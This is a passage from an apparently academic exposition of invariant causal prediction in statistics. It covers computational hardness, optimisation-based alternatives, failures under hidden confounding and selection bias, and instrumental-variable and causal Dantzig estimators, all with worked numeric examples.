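The regression removes the coefficients, and dividing by the length removes the scale of the noise. The error rate is therefore α at any sample size, apart from simulation error, which we can make as small as we like by using more draws.

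The analyst places a grid of possible change points over the sequence and compares the blocks between them. Within each block, a regression of the scaled residuals on the predictors gives coefficients and a variance. The test statistic is either the largest difference between blocks or the sum of the differences. The comparisons overlap heavily, but the threshold accounts for this because it is computed from simulated data using the same comparisons.

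Comparing coefficients and variances separately is better than combining them in a single statistic like that of the Chow test. The smallest slope change that can be detected shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2) with the separate comparison, but only like about n^(−1/4) with the combined statistic. This is because the combined statistic measures prediction error, which a small slope change d raises only in proportion to d².

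In many time series, the target also depends on its own past and on past values of the predictors. The method handles this by adding lagged values of all variables to each regression and searching only for causes that act within the same period. A series provides evidence about these immediate effects only if its behaviour changes over time. Too many lags reduce power. In monthly data on the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc, several versions of the test selected Swiss GDP and the share of foreign-currency investments in the central bank's assets with four lags in the regressions, but the p-values tended to rise as the number of lags grew.

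### The cost of testing every set

With any of these tests, ICP still searches over all subsets of the predictors. Ten predictors have about a thousand subsets, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with ten environments of 500 observations, ICP took more than ten seconds for ten predictors. At the same time per subset, 20 predictors would take about three hours and 30 about four months, so the practical limit is roughly 20. Stopping the search early saves time mostly when ICP would report no causes.

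One remedy is to test only small sets. With 100 predictors, there are 166,751 sets of at most three, which is manageable. The guarantee still holds if S* is no larger than the limit, because the proof relies only on the test of S*. If S* is larger, ICP can report a false cause. Suppose Y has two parents, X₁ and X₂, a third variable A affects both, and the environments shift A. If we test only the empty set and single variables, {A} passes and the others fail, so ICP reports A, which is not a parent.

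The other common remedy is preselection, which *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* recommends for large problems, for example with the lasso. ICP then tests only subsets of the remaining variables. It can make a false report only if the preselection drops a member of S* or the test rejects S*. If each event has probability at most α, coverage is at least 1 − 2α, or 90% for α = 0.05. This argument holds even if the preselection and the tests use the same data.

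It is difficult to show that the preselection keeps every cause with probability 1 − α. The lasso can drop a cause with a weak effect, and a fixed limit on the number of variables kept may be smaller than the number of causes. Zhang and colleagues kept ten variables for ICP in their larger simulations, but those with 30 predictors had 12 true causes, so preselection always dropped at least two.

### How hard the search is

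Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general unless P = NP. In the problem they study, the input is the exact covariance matrix of the predictors and their exact covariances with the target in each of two environments. The task is to decide whether some set of predictors has least-squares coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero.

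Finding an invariant set is NP-hard, although checking a proposed set takes only two regressions. Gu and colleagues show this by translating 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into the problem of finding an invariant set. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every condition in a list of conditions such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃". The translation turns any such list into a pair of environments whose invariant sets correspond to the satisfying assignments. A fast algorithm for finding invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

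To rule out that the difficulty comes only from examples in which the data do not determine the causes, Gu and colleagues also restrict the problem to inputs with a "maximum invariant set", an invariant set to which we cannot add any variable that improves the prediction without losing invariance. The problem is still NP-hard, though under a weaker notion that allows the translation to use random choices. It also remains hard if the definition of invariance includes the noise distribution, as in ICP, if each predictor is correlated with only a few others, or if all the sets that are not invariant violate invariance by a wide margin.

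The theorem concerns the worst case as the number of predictors grows, so it does not rule out algorithms that are fast on typical data or that rely on further assumptions. In ordinary variable selection, finding the best small set of predictors is also hard, but the lasso gives reasonable predictions quickly. For the invariant model, however, Gu and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in general.

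### Replacing the tests with an optimisation problem

Several newer methods look for a single invariant model by minimising an objective that combines prediction error with a penalty for lack of invariance. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which Jianqing Fan and colleagues published in 2024, minimises

Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − Xβ)²] + γ Σⱼ Σₑ (Eₑ[(Y − Xβ)Xⱼ])²

where Eₑ is the average in environment e and the sum over j includes only predictors with a nonzero coefficient. The penalty is zero if, in every environment, the residuals are uncorrelated with all the predictors that the model uses. This means that the same β is the least-squares solution in each environment. With a large γ, EILLS therefore chooses the most accurate model among those with invariant coefficients.

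This choice is correct under an identification condition. Some predictors outside S* are correlated with the noise in Y's equation, and effects of Y are the usual case. The condition is that the least-squares coefficients differ between environments for every set that contains such a predictor. In the worked example with Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + δ, ICP and EILLS need different environments. With unlimited data and a large γ, they give these results:

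| Change from the first environment | ICP reports | EILLS selects |
|---|---|---|
| Larger variance of the cause X₁ | X₁ | X₁ and X₂ |
| Larger noise in the effect X₂ | Nothing | X₁ |
| Both, in separate environments | X₁ | X₁ |

In the first row, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are both invariant, and EILLS selects the second because it predicts better. In the second row, the empty set and {X₁} are invariant, and EILLS correctly selects {X₁} for the same reason. According to Gu and colleagues, when data are unlimited but the environments are not informative enough, ICP generally leaves out causes, while EILLS adds non-causal variables from the Markov blanket.

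EILLS saves no time by itself, since an exact solution still requires a search over all sets. A second method from overlapping authors, known as FAIR, replaces the linear model with a neural network g that predicts Y from a selected set of variables. For each environment, another network fₑ looks for a pattern in the residuals, using only the selected variables. The penalty is the largest value that these networks can give to

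Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − g)fₑ − ½fₑ²]

The maximum over the functions fₑ is half the mean squared gap between g and the average of Y given the selected variables, summed over the environments, so it is zero when g equals that average in every environment. FAIR needs an identification condition like that of EILLS, but does not require linearity. It replaces the yes-or-no choice of variables with a random approximation that ordinary gradient methods can handle. Gu and colleagues note that this can work well in practice, but that the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

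Bayesian invariant prediction, introduced by Luhuan Wu and colleagues in 2025, treats the invariant set as unknown, with a probability distribution over the possible sets. Each predictor has a hidden indicator that is 1 if the variable belongs to the set. The model requires the whole distribution of Y given the set to be the same in every environment, and the data then determine how probable each set is. Exact computation again requires going through all the sets. Faster approximations exist, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they have no bound on their error.

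NegDRO, published in 2024 by a group that includes Bühlmann, avoids the choice of sets altogether and estimates only a vector of coefficients. Let Rₑ(β) be the mean squared error of the linear rule β in environment e. NegDRO minimises the largest weighted sum of these errors, with weights that add up to 1 but may be as low as −γ. The largest sum puts all the free weight on the environment with the largest error, R_max, so the objective equals

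R_max(β) + γ Σₑ (R_max(β) − Rₑ(β))

With a large γ, NegDRO searches for a prediction rule whose error is the same in every environment. Equal errors are a much weaker requirement than full conditional independence, so the method needs more assumptions about the system. All the equations must be linear, and the environments may differ only through changes added to the predictors' noise. However, the method scales to many predictors and can work with some hidden confounding.

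Gu and colleagues also propose a compromise. They fit one regression to the pooled data with a lasso-type penalty. The penalty on a variable is heavier the more the predictions change across environments when the regression includes that variable. They compute these penalty weights from sets of variables of limited size. Small sets are enough if the dependence among the variables has a suitable simple structure. Otherwise, the method may have to consider sets of every size, and the amount of computation is exponential again.

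### Mixed-integer programming

Zhang and colleagues keep the yes-or-no choice of variables but search more cleverly. For a set S, let β^(e,S) be the least-squares coefficients in environment e and ν^(e,S) the residual variance. Their invariance score is

I(S) = Σ ω^(e,f) [ ‖β^(e,S) − β^(f,S)‖² + ρ(ν^(e,S) − ν^(f,S))² ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of environments e and f, the weights ω^(e,f) add up to 1, and ρ sets the importance of the variances. The score is zero exactly when both the coefficients and the residual variance are invariant.

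Including the variance makes a difference in an example that Gu and colleagues take from the work on EILLS. Y has variance 1, half of it due to a cause X₁. Its effect is X₂ = sY + δ, where δ has variance 1 and s is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. The slope of Y on X₂ is 0.4 in both environments, and the average squared error is ½ whether we use X₁ or X₂, so EILLS can't distinguish the cause from the effect. But the residual variance given X₂ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, so the score for {X₂} is not zero.

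The score can be used in two procedures. The first minimises the sum of the prediction error, the score and a small penalty for each selected variable. Like EILLS, it can select effects of Y if the environments do not disturb them. The second tests one variable at a time by finding the lowest score among all sets that exclude it. If that score is clearly above zero, every invariant set must contain the variable. In the worked example where the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4, the sets without X₁ are the empty set, with a score of 9, and {X₂}, with a score of 1/18 (taking ρ = 1). The minimum is positive, so X₁ is a cause. Among the sets without X₂, {X₁} has a score of zero, so the test does not identify X₂ as a cause.

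Both procedures become convex mixed-integer programs, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1 and the rest of the problem is convex. Each predictor has one of these 0-or-1 variables. If it is 0, the predictor's coefficient is zero in every environment, and if it is 1, the predictor must be uncorrelated with the residuals in every environment. These conditions force the coefficients to be the least-squares ones and make the residual variance linear in the coefficients, so the score is a convex quadratic function.

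A standard solver uses branch and bound. It lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy problem whose minimum cannot be higher than the true one. If this lower bound for a family of sets is no better than the value of the best set found so far, the solver discards the family without examining its members. If it stops early, the gap between the best value and the lower bound shows how far from optimal the answer could be. The worst-case running time is still exponential, as the hardness result suggests it must be, and in the simulations the running time rose quickly with the number of predictors. A simpler heuristic that adds or removes one variable at a time was much faster and estimated the coefficients about equally well.

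The heuristic is riskier in the tests because if it misses the set with the lowest score, the computed minimum is too large, which makes a false report more likely. Zhang and colleagues used the heuristic in their simulated tests, but coverage stayed above 95%. A cautious analyst could use the solver's lower bound as the test statistic instead.

### Problem sizes and error guarantees

The table gives the largest problem on which Zhang and colleagues ran each method. Other implementations may go further.

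| Method | Number of predictors | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|
| EILLS | 15, after preselection | Finds the causes with enough data, under its identification condition |
| FAIR | 11 | The same for nonlinear models, if the algorithm reaches the minimum |
| Bayesian invariant prediction | 11 | Probabilities for sets, with no fixed error rate |
| NegDRO | 100 | Estimates the coefficients, under its assumptions about the whole system |
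| Mixed-integer estimator | 50 with the solver, 100 with the heuristic | Finds the causes with enough data, under a weaker condition than EILLS |
| Mixed-integer test | 13 | No false causes with probability 1 − α, in the limit of large samples |

FAIR took more than 1,000 seconds to run on its 11 predictors and found none of the causes. The solver had a limit of 180 seconds per problem, so its results with 50 predictors may not all be proven optima.

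None of these methods keeps ICP's guarantee, which holds in finite samples and for any choice of environments. The mixed-integer test comes closest because it does not require the environments to identify all the causes. But its threshold comes from a bootstrap, a simulation of the sampling error that is accurate only in large samples. Its proof also assumes that a preliminary search has found every invariant set that excludes the variable being tested. Finally, the test divides α by the number of predictors. This looks stricter than necessary by the argument Li and Goeman used for ICP, because every false report again requires an unusually high score for the same set, S*.

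For linear models with normal noise, the sequential test keeps the finite-sample guarantee, and so does ICP with a correct limit on set size. If there are too many predictors for either, an optimisation method could preselect variables, and ICP could then test the subsets of those variables. EILLS and the mixed-integer estimator are natural candidates for preselection because they tend to include too many variables rather than too few. The coverage of the combined procedure would still depend on how reliably the preselection keeps every cause.

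## Hidden confounders and other failures of the assumptions

If preselection drops one of the target's causes, the later tests run as if that cause had never been measured. Peters and colleagues therefore count causes dropped this way among the hidden variables that could explain ICP's errors on the yeast data. Whether a hidden variable harms the results depends on how it is connected to the other variables.

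### Hidden variables that do no harm

Proposition 4 of the 2016 paper gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the observed parents of Y to satisfy Assumption 1 despite hidden variables.

The first condition is that no hidden variable affects Y directly. Suppose that wind, which is not recorded, influences the rainfall and the gauge reading but does not directly affect the river. The river's equation still contains only the rainfall and the river's own noise. The wind may also differ between environments, since this only adds another source of variation in the predictors.

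The second condition allows hidden variables that do affect Y directly. Suppose that a dam upstream releases an unrecorded amount of water D, so that

Y = X₁ + D + ε

D can then count as part of Y's noise if no environment intervenes on Y, D or anything that influences D, and no open path connects D with the observed parents of Y.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the dam's operator releases more water when it rains, so that D = ½X₁ + ν with independent noise ν, then Y = 1.5X₁ + ν + ε. The set {X₁} is still invariant, but its coefficient is the total effect of rain, 1.5, instead of the direct effect, 1. Problems arise when the hidden variable and the observed cause are dependent for another reason, such as the hidden variable affecting the cause.

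### A confounder that leaves nothing to report

In the earlier example of confounding, the set containing only the rain was not invariant, because air temperature affected both the rain and the river. With X for the rain and H for the hidden temperature, the equations are

X = H + η  
Y = X + H + ε

where H, η and ε are independent and have variance 1. In a second environment, the variance of η rises to 4.

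| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 6 | Variance of Y is 9 | No |
| X | Slope 1.5, residual variance 1.5 | Slope 1.2, residual variance 1.8 | No |

The slope on X is greater than 1 because a high X partly indicates a high H, which also raises Y directly. When η varies more, X is a weaker indicator of H, so the slope moves towards 1. In the graph, the path E → X → Y is open unless we condition on X, but conditioning on X opens the path E → X ← H → Y, so no set of observed variables blocks both.

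With enough data, the test therefore rejects both sets, and ICP identifies no causes. It misses a real cause but doesn't falsely identify one. In a table of ICP's failures drawn up for the 2016 discussion, the Stanford group listed this as the general result of leaving out a confounder, which they considered equivalent to an intervention on Y.

Two other contributions to the discussion suggest that this problem is common in data about people. Jason Fine and Michael Hudgens thought ICP was better suited to controlled laboratory experiments than to human populations, where unmeasured causes may differ between groups. Richardson and Robins noted that the analysis of American school pupils used a version of ICP that assumes no hidden variables, although one might expect them in such data.

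### A confounder that leads to the wrong variable

The Stanford table is too optimistic, as an example in an appendix to the 2016 paper shows. Its graph is X₁ → X₂ → Y, with a hidden variable H that affects both X₂ and Y, and the environments differ in X₁. For the river, X₁ could be rain, X₂ soil moisture and H melting snow, which wets the soil and also runs directly into the river. One set of equations with this graph is

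X₁ = ε₁  
X₂ = X₁ + H + ε₂  
Y = X₂ + H + ε

Suppose H and all the noise terms have variance 1 in the first environment, and the variance of ε₁ rises to 4 in the second.

| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 7 | Variance of Y is 10 | No |
| X₁ | Slope 1, residual variance 6 | Slope 1, residual variance 6 | Yes |
| X₂ | Slope 1.33, residual variance 1.67 | Slope 1.17, residual variance 1.83 | No |
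| X₁ and X₂ | Slopes −0.5 and 1.5, residual variance 1.5 | Slopes −0.5 and 1.5, residual variance 1.5 | Yes |

The invariant sets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so ICP returns X₁. But X₁ is only an indirect cause of Y, and the set containing just the direct cause, {X₂}, is not invariant. With unlimited data, the confidence region for the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ consists of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5), which excludes the true direct effects, (0, 1). Rain has a negative coefficient in the larger model, although more rain always raises the river, because for a given soil moisture, more rain means that less of the moisture came from snow, and less snowmelt means a lower river.

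More data makes this error more likely. With 100 observations per environment and α = 0.05, Method I rejects {X₂} in only about 15% of samples. When it accepts {X₂}, the accepted sets usually have no variable in common, so ICP reports nothing. With 1,000 observations per environment, Method I rejects {X₂} in about 80% of samples, and ICP then usually reports X₁.

The theorem behind the coverage guarantee is still correct here. It covers any set that satisfies Assumption 1, and {X₁} does. But Proposition 1, which would have identified such a set with the direct causes, fails. The error is fairly mild, since raising X₁ by one unit would raise Y by one unit on average.

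The outcome depends on where the environments differ. If the second environment had changed the noise of X₂ instead of X₁, no set would have been invariant, and ICP would have reported nothing. ICP fails to find X₂, the only observed direct cause, with either kind of environment.

### Why only ancestors remain

Proposition 5 of the 2016 paper shows that, under its assumptions and with unlimited data, hidden confounders can lead the method to report an indirect cause of Y as a direct one, but not to report a variable that isn't a cause of Y. The proposition allows any number of hidden variables. It assumes that no arrows point into the extra environment node E, and that the joint distribution of all the variables, including E and the hidden ones, is faithful to the graph containing them. Every variable that belongs to all the invariant sets is then an ancestor of Y.

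The proof starts with an arbitrary invariant set and removes everything that is not an ancestor:

1. Under faithfulness, a set S is invariant exactly when it d-separates E from Y.
2. If S contains variables that are not ancestors of Y, choose one of them, W, that has no directed path to any other member of S. Remove W from S.
3. Paths from E to Y that do not pass through W remain blocked. Conditioning on a variable that is not on a path can only open the path, so removing it cannot.
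4. If a path enters W through both of its arrows, W is a collider on that path. The remaining set contains neither W nor any of its descendants, so W blocks the path.
5. If a path leaves W through an outgoing arrow, it cannot follow forward arrows all the way to Y, because W is not an ancestor of Y. It cannot follow them to E either, because no arrow points into E. It must therefore meet an opposing arrow at some descendant of W. This descendant is a collider, and the remaining set contains neither it nor any of its descendants, so it blocks the path.
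6. The smaller set is therefore invariant too. Repeating the removal gives an invariant set that contains only ancestors of Y, and the variables common to all invariant sets must belong to it.

In the original river example with altered rainfall, this procedure removes the gauge from the invariant set {rain, gauge} and leaves {rain}. If no set is invariant, ICP reports nothing, and the proposition holds trivially.

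Bühlmann considers this result useful in practice because ICP can still find variables that affect Y indirectly. Researchers who know where they intervened can sometimes reach the same conclusion more simply. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) describes a method from genetics that intervenes on each variable in turn and records which other variables respond. If Y responds to an intervention on X₁ alone, X₁ must be an ancestor of Y, even if there are confounders. With ICP, researchers can reach this conclusion without knowing which variable the intervention acted on.

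### Faithfulness or no confounders

Proposition 5 requires faithfulness, which the original guarantee does not. Mooij compared ICP with Cooper's 1997 method to show this trade-off. If there are hidden confounders, the parents of Y may not be invariant, and ICP's main idea then reduces to Cooper's method, which relies on faithfulness. Mooij asked whether some version of ICP could work without assuming either faithfulness or the absence of hidden confounders.

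Mooij stated Cooper's inference too broadly. In his version, if Y depends on the environment but is independent of it given a set S, then every variable in S is an ancestor of Y. This is true when S contains a single variable, but {rain, gauge} is a counterexample for larger sets. The inference holds for sets that stop being invariant when we remove any member, which are the sets that invariant ancestry search uses.

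Richardson and Robins partly answered Mooij's question by pointing out that the conclusion of Proposition 5 holds without faithfulness if E comes before all the other variables in time and some set of observed variables d-separates E from Y. A minimal separating set contains only ancestors of E or Y, and E has no ancestors among the other variables, so every member is an ancestor of Y. The set is also invariant, because d-separation guarantees independence. ICP can therefore return only members of this set.

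In the example with rain and soil moisture, the conclusion that ICP reports only ancestors does not depend on faithfulness, because {X₁} d-separates E from Y. In the example with X = H + η, no set d-separates E from Y, and only faithfulness rules out a set that is invariant by coincidence.

Peters and colleagues replied that they had assumed faithfulness to cover cases without a separating set, such as an environment that acts directly on Y, and that the choice could be seen as a matter of taste. But the two assumptions lead to different guarantees in finite samples. If a separating set exists, there is an invariant set of ancestors, and a valid test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. The reported set then contains only ancestors with at least that probability, even if the test has little power to reject other sets. Bühlmann states the same bound for hidden confounding in general,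 assuming faithfulness. Without a separating set, however, the bound is not guaranteed in a finite sample, because there is no invariant set for the test to accept.

### When the true set fails and a wrong one passes

If no set of variables is invariant, ICP avoids false reports only if its test is powerful enough to reject every set. Peters and colleagues therefore limit their claim that ICP reports nothing in this case to tests with maximal power. A less powerful test may reject the set of true causes but accept a wrong set.

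To see how this can happen, take the example X = H + η and Y = X + H + ε, and add an effect of the target,

Z = Y + δ

where δ has variance 0.5. As before, the variance of η rises from 1 to 4. The last column gives the value that Method I's statistic approaches in large samples when it predicts environment 2 from environment 1.

| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
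| None | Variance of Y is 6 | Variance of Y is 9 | 1.50 |
| X | Slope 1.5, residual variance 1.5 | Slope 1.2, residual variance 1.8 | 1.50 |
| Z | Slope 0.92, residual variance 0.46 | Slope 0.95, residual variance 0.47 | 1.04 |
| X and Z | Slopes 0.38 and 0.75, residual variance 0.38 | Slopes 0.26 and 0.78, residual variance 0.39 | 1.13 |

None of the sets is invariant, so with unlimited data ICP would report nothing. With 400 observations per environment and α = 0.05, Method I rejects a set when the statistic exceeds about 1.22. It rejects the empty set and {X} each in about 98% of samples, but accepts {Z} in more than 90%. ICP therefore reports Z, an effect of the target, as a cause in about nine samples out of ten. Rejecting {Z} reliably would take more than 30,000 observations per environment.

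The set {Z} is hard to reject because Z follows Y closely. The best prediction of Y from Z is nearly Z itself, whatever produced Y, so a change elsewhere in the system hardly affects that prediction. An accurate measurement or immediate consequence of the target often has this property. This is also a case of near-unfaithfulness, since Y depends only slightly on E given Z.

For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues required the best-fitting set to have a p-value above 0.1. That cutoff would not catch most of these false reports, because {Z} usually fits well. Such a cutoff helps when every set fits badly, but it can't detect that the best-fitting set is the wrong one.

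### Selection of observations

Even with unlimited data, selection bias can make ICP report a variable that is not an ancestor of the target, which confounding cannot do. Linbo Wang, Shizhe Chen and Ali Shojaie raised the case where X and Y both influence whether an observation enters the data. ICP may then report X as a cause of Y even though X has no effect on Y.

Suppose X and Y are unrelated illnesses and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. The data come from hospitals in two towns, A and B. Illness Y affects 10% of people in both towns, while illness X affects 10% in town A and 30% in town B.

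| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients with Y | 53% | 27% |
| Share with Y among patients who have X | 10% | 10% |
| Share with Y among patients who do not have X | 100% | 100% |

Suppose illnesses X and Y can each lead to hospital admission, X does not cause Y, and the data cover only hospital patients from different towns. Keeping only the patients conditions on admission, a common effect of X and Y, which makes the two illnesses dependent. The empty set is not invariant, because the share of patients with Y differs between the towns, but {X} is. ICP therefore reports X as a cause of Y, and more data would only make this false report more certain.

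Richardson and Robins made the same point about Proposition 5. Without selection, its conclusions are essentially those of fast causal inference, an older algorithm for data with hidden variables, but with selection, the variables that ICP reports need not be ancestors of Y. Wang, Chen and Shojaie added that, if faithfulness holds, methods that search for a graph can account for selection, and asked whether ICP could be extended to do so.

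Peters and colleagues accepted the criticism but argued that such a report can still be useful for prediction. If the selection works the same way in every environment of interest, and the invariance holds there too, predictions of Y from the reported variables remain valid. For instance, the rule in the table would also work in a third town whose hospital admits patients the same way.

The defence includes a concession that the report can mislead someone who wants to intervene on X in a way that does not occur in the data. If doctors cured illness X in patients who were already in hospital, the rule would predict that the share of these patients with Y rises from 10% to 100%, but it would stay at 10%. Someone who uses ICP to choose a treatment needs this kind of prediction, so the defence does not help them.

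### Environments that change the target

Assumption 1 also fails if an environment acts on Y directly, which is harder to rule out for many interventions than for gene deletions. Waldorp and colleagues consider experiments on attitudes to eating meat, in which people read a scenario aimed at one attitude and then answer questions about all of them. A scenario about the meat industry's carbon emissions is meant to change opinions on environmental harm, but it could also directly change the attitude chosen as Y.

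Under faithfulness, no set is invariant when E has an arrow to Y, because nothing can block that path. With enough data ICP then reports nothing, which Bühlmann describes as a conservative answer. This is conservative only if the tests are powerful enough to reject every set. In the earlier case, the second environment of the worked example doubles the variance of ε, the target's noise. With 200 observations per environment and α = 0.05, Method I usually rejects the empty set and {X₁} but accepts {X₂}. As a result, ICP reports X₂, an effect of Y, in more than half of all samples.

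Peters and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis for cases where interventions on Y are rare. They assume that Y is directly affected in at most V environments, without knowing which. A set then counts as invariant if it is invariant across all but at most V environments. The procedure tests the set at level α on every collection that omits at most V environments, and rejects it only if every test rejects. This preserves the coverage guarantee because one of these collections consists of exactly the environments in which Y is not directly affected, and the test on that collection rejects S* with probability at most α.

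With ten environments and V = 2, there are 56 collections to test for each set of predictors. The loss of power can be a more serious problem than the computation. In the river example with three environments (the original setting, the damaged gauge and the altered rainfall), ordinary ICP identifies rain as a cause. If we allow for one bad environment, the procedure can leave out the altered rainfall. The river's height has the same distribution in the other two environments, so the empty set passes and ICP returns no causes. This test can find a cause only if there is still enough evidence for it after any V environments are removed.

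In their reply to the discussion, Peters and colleagues suggested another approach, which they had used on protein signalling data. It runs ICP on every pair of environments, corrects the significance level for the number of pairs (28 for eight environments), and reports every variable found in any pair. If an environment in a pair acts on the target, ICP should generally report nothing for that pair, but other pairs can still reveal causes. The correction limits false reports from pairs in which the invariance assumption holds. It doesn't protect against false reports from pairs in which the target changed but the tests were too weak to reject every set. Because the method takes a union, a single false report from such a pair ends up in the final result.

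### Models that are almost invariant

Hansen objected that exact invariance is too much to expect. Gene expression is a dynamic biochemical process, so a structural equation model of measurements at one point in time is at best an approximation. If every set of predictors violates invariance slightly, a powerful test rejects them all. Hansen agreed that this prevents false findings, but found it unattractive when some models are nearly invariant. He also considered ICP fragile, because a single bad environment can prevent it from identifying any causes.

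Larger samples make tests more likely to reject invariance because of small violations. Suppose the slope of Y on its only cause is 1 in one environment and 1.05 in another, and the cause and the noise have variance 1 in both. Using the average slope in both environments would increase the mean squared prediction error by less than 0.1%. But with 10,000 observations per environment, a test that compares the two slopes directly rejects invariance in more than 90% of samples.

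If only the coefficients or only the noise distribution is the same in every environment, Bühlmann suggests testing that part alone as a partial remedy. In the worked example where the variance of ε doubles, {X₁} would pass a test of the coefficients, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 in both environments. But the empty set would also pass, because its only coefficient is the mean of Y, which has not changed. ICP could find X₁ this way only if the environments also shifted the mean of X₁.

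Hansen asked for a method to find a model that is approximately invariant in some well-defined sense, and Bühlmann also recommends searching for approximate invariance when exact invariance fails. Choosing the set closest to invariance is risky if there may be hidden confounders. In the example with the confounder H and the effect Z, {Z} has the statistic closest to 1 of the four sets, while the statistic for {X}, the true cause, is no closer to 1 than the empty set's. A tolerance large enough to accept {X} would also accept every other set, and a smaller one could select the effect.

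## Estimating causal effects despite hidden confounders

In the earlier example with a hidden confounder,

X = H + η  
Y = X + H + ε

no set of predictors is invariant, even though one more unit of rain X raises the river Y by one unit in every environment. Ordinary ICP finds nothing because the hidden temperature H makes the river's noise depend on the rain. Several methods can recover the effect by requiring less than an invariant conditional distribution. They look for a coefficient γ that keeps some simpler property of the residual Y − Xγ the same across environments, such as its distribution or its covariance with the rain, and they allow the residual to depend on the rain. In exchange, most of them assume more about the hidden variable or about how the environments differ.

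### Matching the distribution of the residuals

Peters and colleagues described the first such method in the 2016 paper. Their model is

X = f(E, H, Y, η)  
Y = Xγ* + g(H, ε)

where E is the environment, X may contain several predictors, and f and g are unknown functions. E, H, η and ε must be independent of one another. The function f can be anything, so the environment may change the predictors in any way, hidden variables may affect them, and there may even be feedback from the target to the predictors. But the environment must not affect the hidden variables or act on Y directly.

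A set S of predictors passes if there is a coefficient vector γ, with zeros for all predictors outside S, such that the residual Y − Xγ has the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary ICP also requires the residual to be independent of the predictors in S. Without that requirement, the condition is the "weak invariance" mentioned earlier.

In the example, the residual is

Y − Xγ = (2 − γ)H + (1 − γ)η + ε

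Let all the variables be normal with mean zero. H and ε have variance 1 throughout, while the variance of η rises from 1 to 4 in the second environment. The table gives the residual variance for several values of γ.

| γ | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 1.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Only the true effect, γ = 1, gives the same variance in both environments. It isn't the best predictor in either, because the least-squares slopes are still 1.5 and 1.2.

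ICP can test this weaker condition instead of the original one. The reported variables are then all direct causes with probability at least 1 − α (Proposition 2 of the 2016 paper). The original proof still applies because the residual at γ = γ* is g(H, ε), and its distribution cannot depend on E when H and ε do not.

Proposition 3 gives a case in which the method finds all the causes. Suppose the second environment adds a disturbance Z to the predictors, with mean zero and independent of everything else. Suppose also that Z affects every linear combination of the predictors. For any γ other than the true γ*, the residual then contains the extra term Z(γ* − γ) in the second environment only, which increases its variance there, so only γ* gives a residual with the same distribution in both environments. If the test always detects such differences, the reported set is exactly the set of causes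 with probability at least 1 − α.

Under other changes, the true coefficient still passes, but other values may pass too. Suppose the second environment doubles the effect of temperature on rain, so that X = 2H + η, and leaves the variance of η at 1. The residual then has the same distribution in both environments for γ = 1 and for γ = 5/3. Since zero does not pass, ICP can still identify rain as a cause, but it can't determine which of the two values is the effect.

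γ is hard to find because least squares does not return the right value. Peters and colleagues suggest testing a grid of values, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of predictors. With 100 values per coefficient, two predictors require 10,000 tests and five require ten billion. They did not apply the method to data and left a faster test as an open problem.

### Instrumental variables

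Economists have long used instrumental variables for the same problem, on the further condition that the instrument and the outcome share no hidden causes. The usual method, two-stage least squares, first predicts X from the instrument and then regresses Y on the predicted values. With one predictor and two environments as the instrument, the estimate is

(change in the mean of Y) / (change in the mean of X)

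If average rainfall were 3 units higher in the second environment, the river would be 3 units higher on average, and the estimate would be 3/3 = 1. Temperature does not bias this ratio because its distribution is the same in both environments.

When only the variance of rainfall changes, neither mean changes and the ratio is undefined. Two-stage least squares also needs at least as many instruments as predictors. A single comparison between two environments provides only one instrument, so it can estimate only one coefficient. The residual-distribution condition has neither limitation, because it uses the whole distribution, and a change in the variances can identify many coefficients at once.

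In their preprint, Peters and colleagues listed a third limitation, that the target must not influence the predictors. Two-stage least squares does not have this limitation in linear models. As long as the instrument is independent of the rest of Y's equation, the ratio above equals the effect even if Y also influences the predictor. Economists use the method, for instance, to estimate how demand responds to price when demand also affects price.

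In the published discussion, Thomas Richardson and James Robins objected that the paper did not fully represent the literature on instruments. They cited papers by Whitney Newey in 1990 and by Robins and Anastasios Tsiatis in 1991 that assume a parametric structural model with an error term independent of the instrument. This is essentially the residual-distribution condition with the environment as the instrument, so the condition predates the 2016 paper, though its use for selecting causes was new. The earlier papers also describe efficient ways to estimate and test the coefficients without a search. Richardson and Robins added that identification in these models depends on the parametric assumptions, without which the data provide only bounds on the effect.

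The discussion also covered weak instruments, which barely affect the predictors and can make two-stage estimates badly misleading. Federico Crudu, Freddy López and Emilio Porcu did not see how the new method could be robust to them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen replied that if the instrument has no effect, the test accepts the empty set and the confidence intervals include zero. A weak instrument therefore gives an uninformative answer rather than a false one. They offered no guarantee for an instrument that is confounded with the outcome.

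### The causal Dantzig

Requiring only a covariance to stay constant avoids the search over γ. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, write the target's equation as Y = Xβ + U, where U contains all other influences on Y, including the hidden ones. With a single predictor, it follows that

Cov(X, Y) = β Var(X) + Cov(X, U)

The last term is the confounding. If it is the same in two environments, it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, which leaves

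β = (change in Cov(X, Y)) / (change in Var(X))

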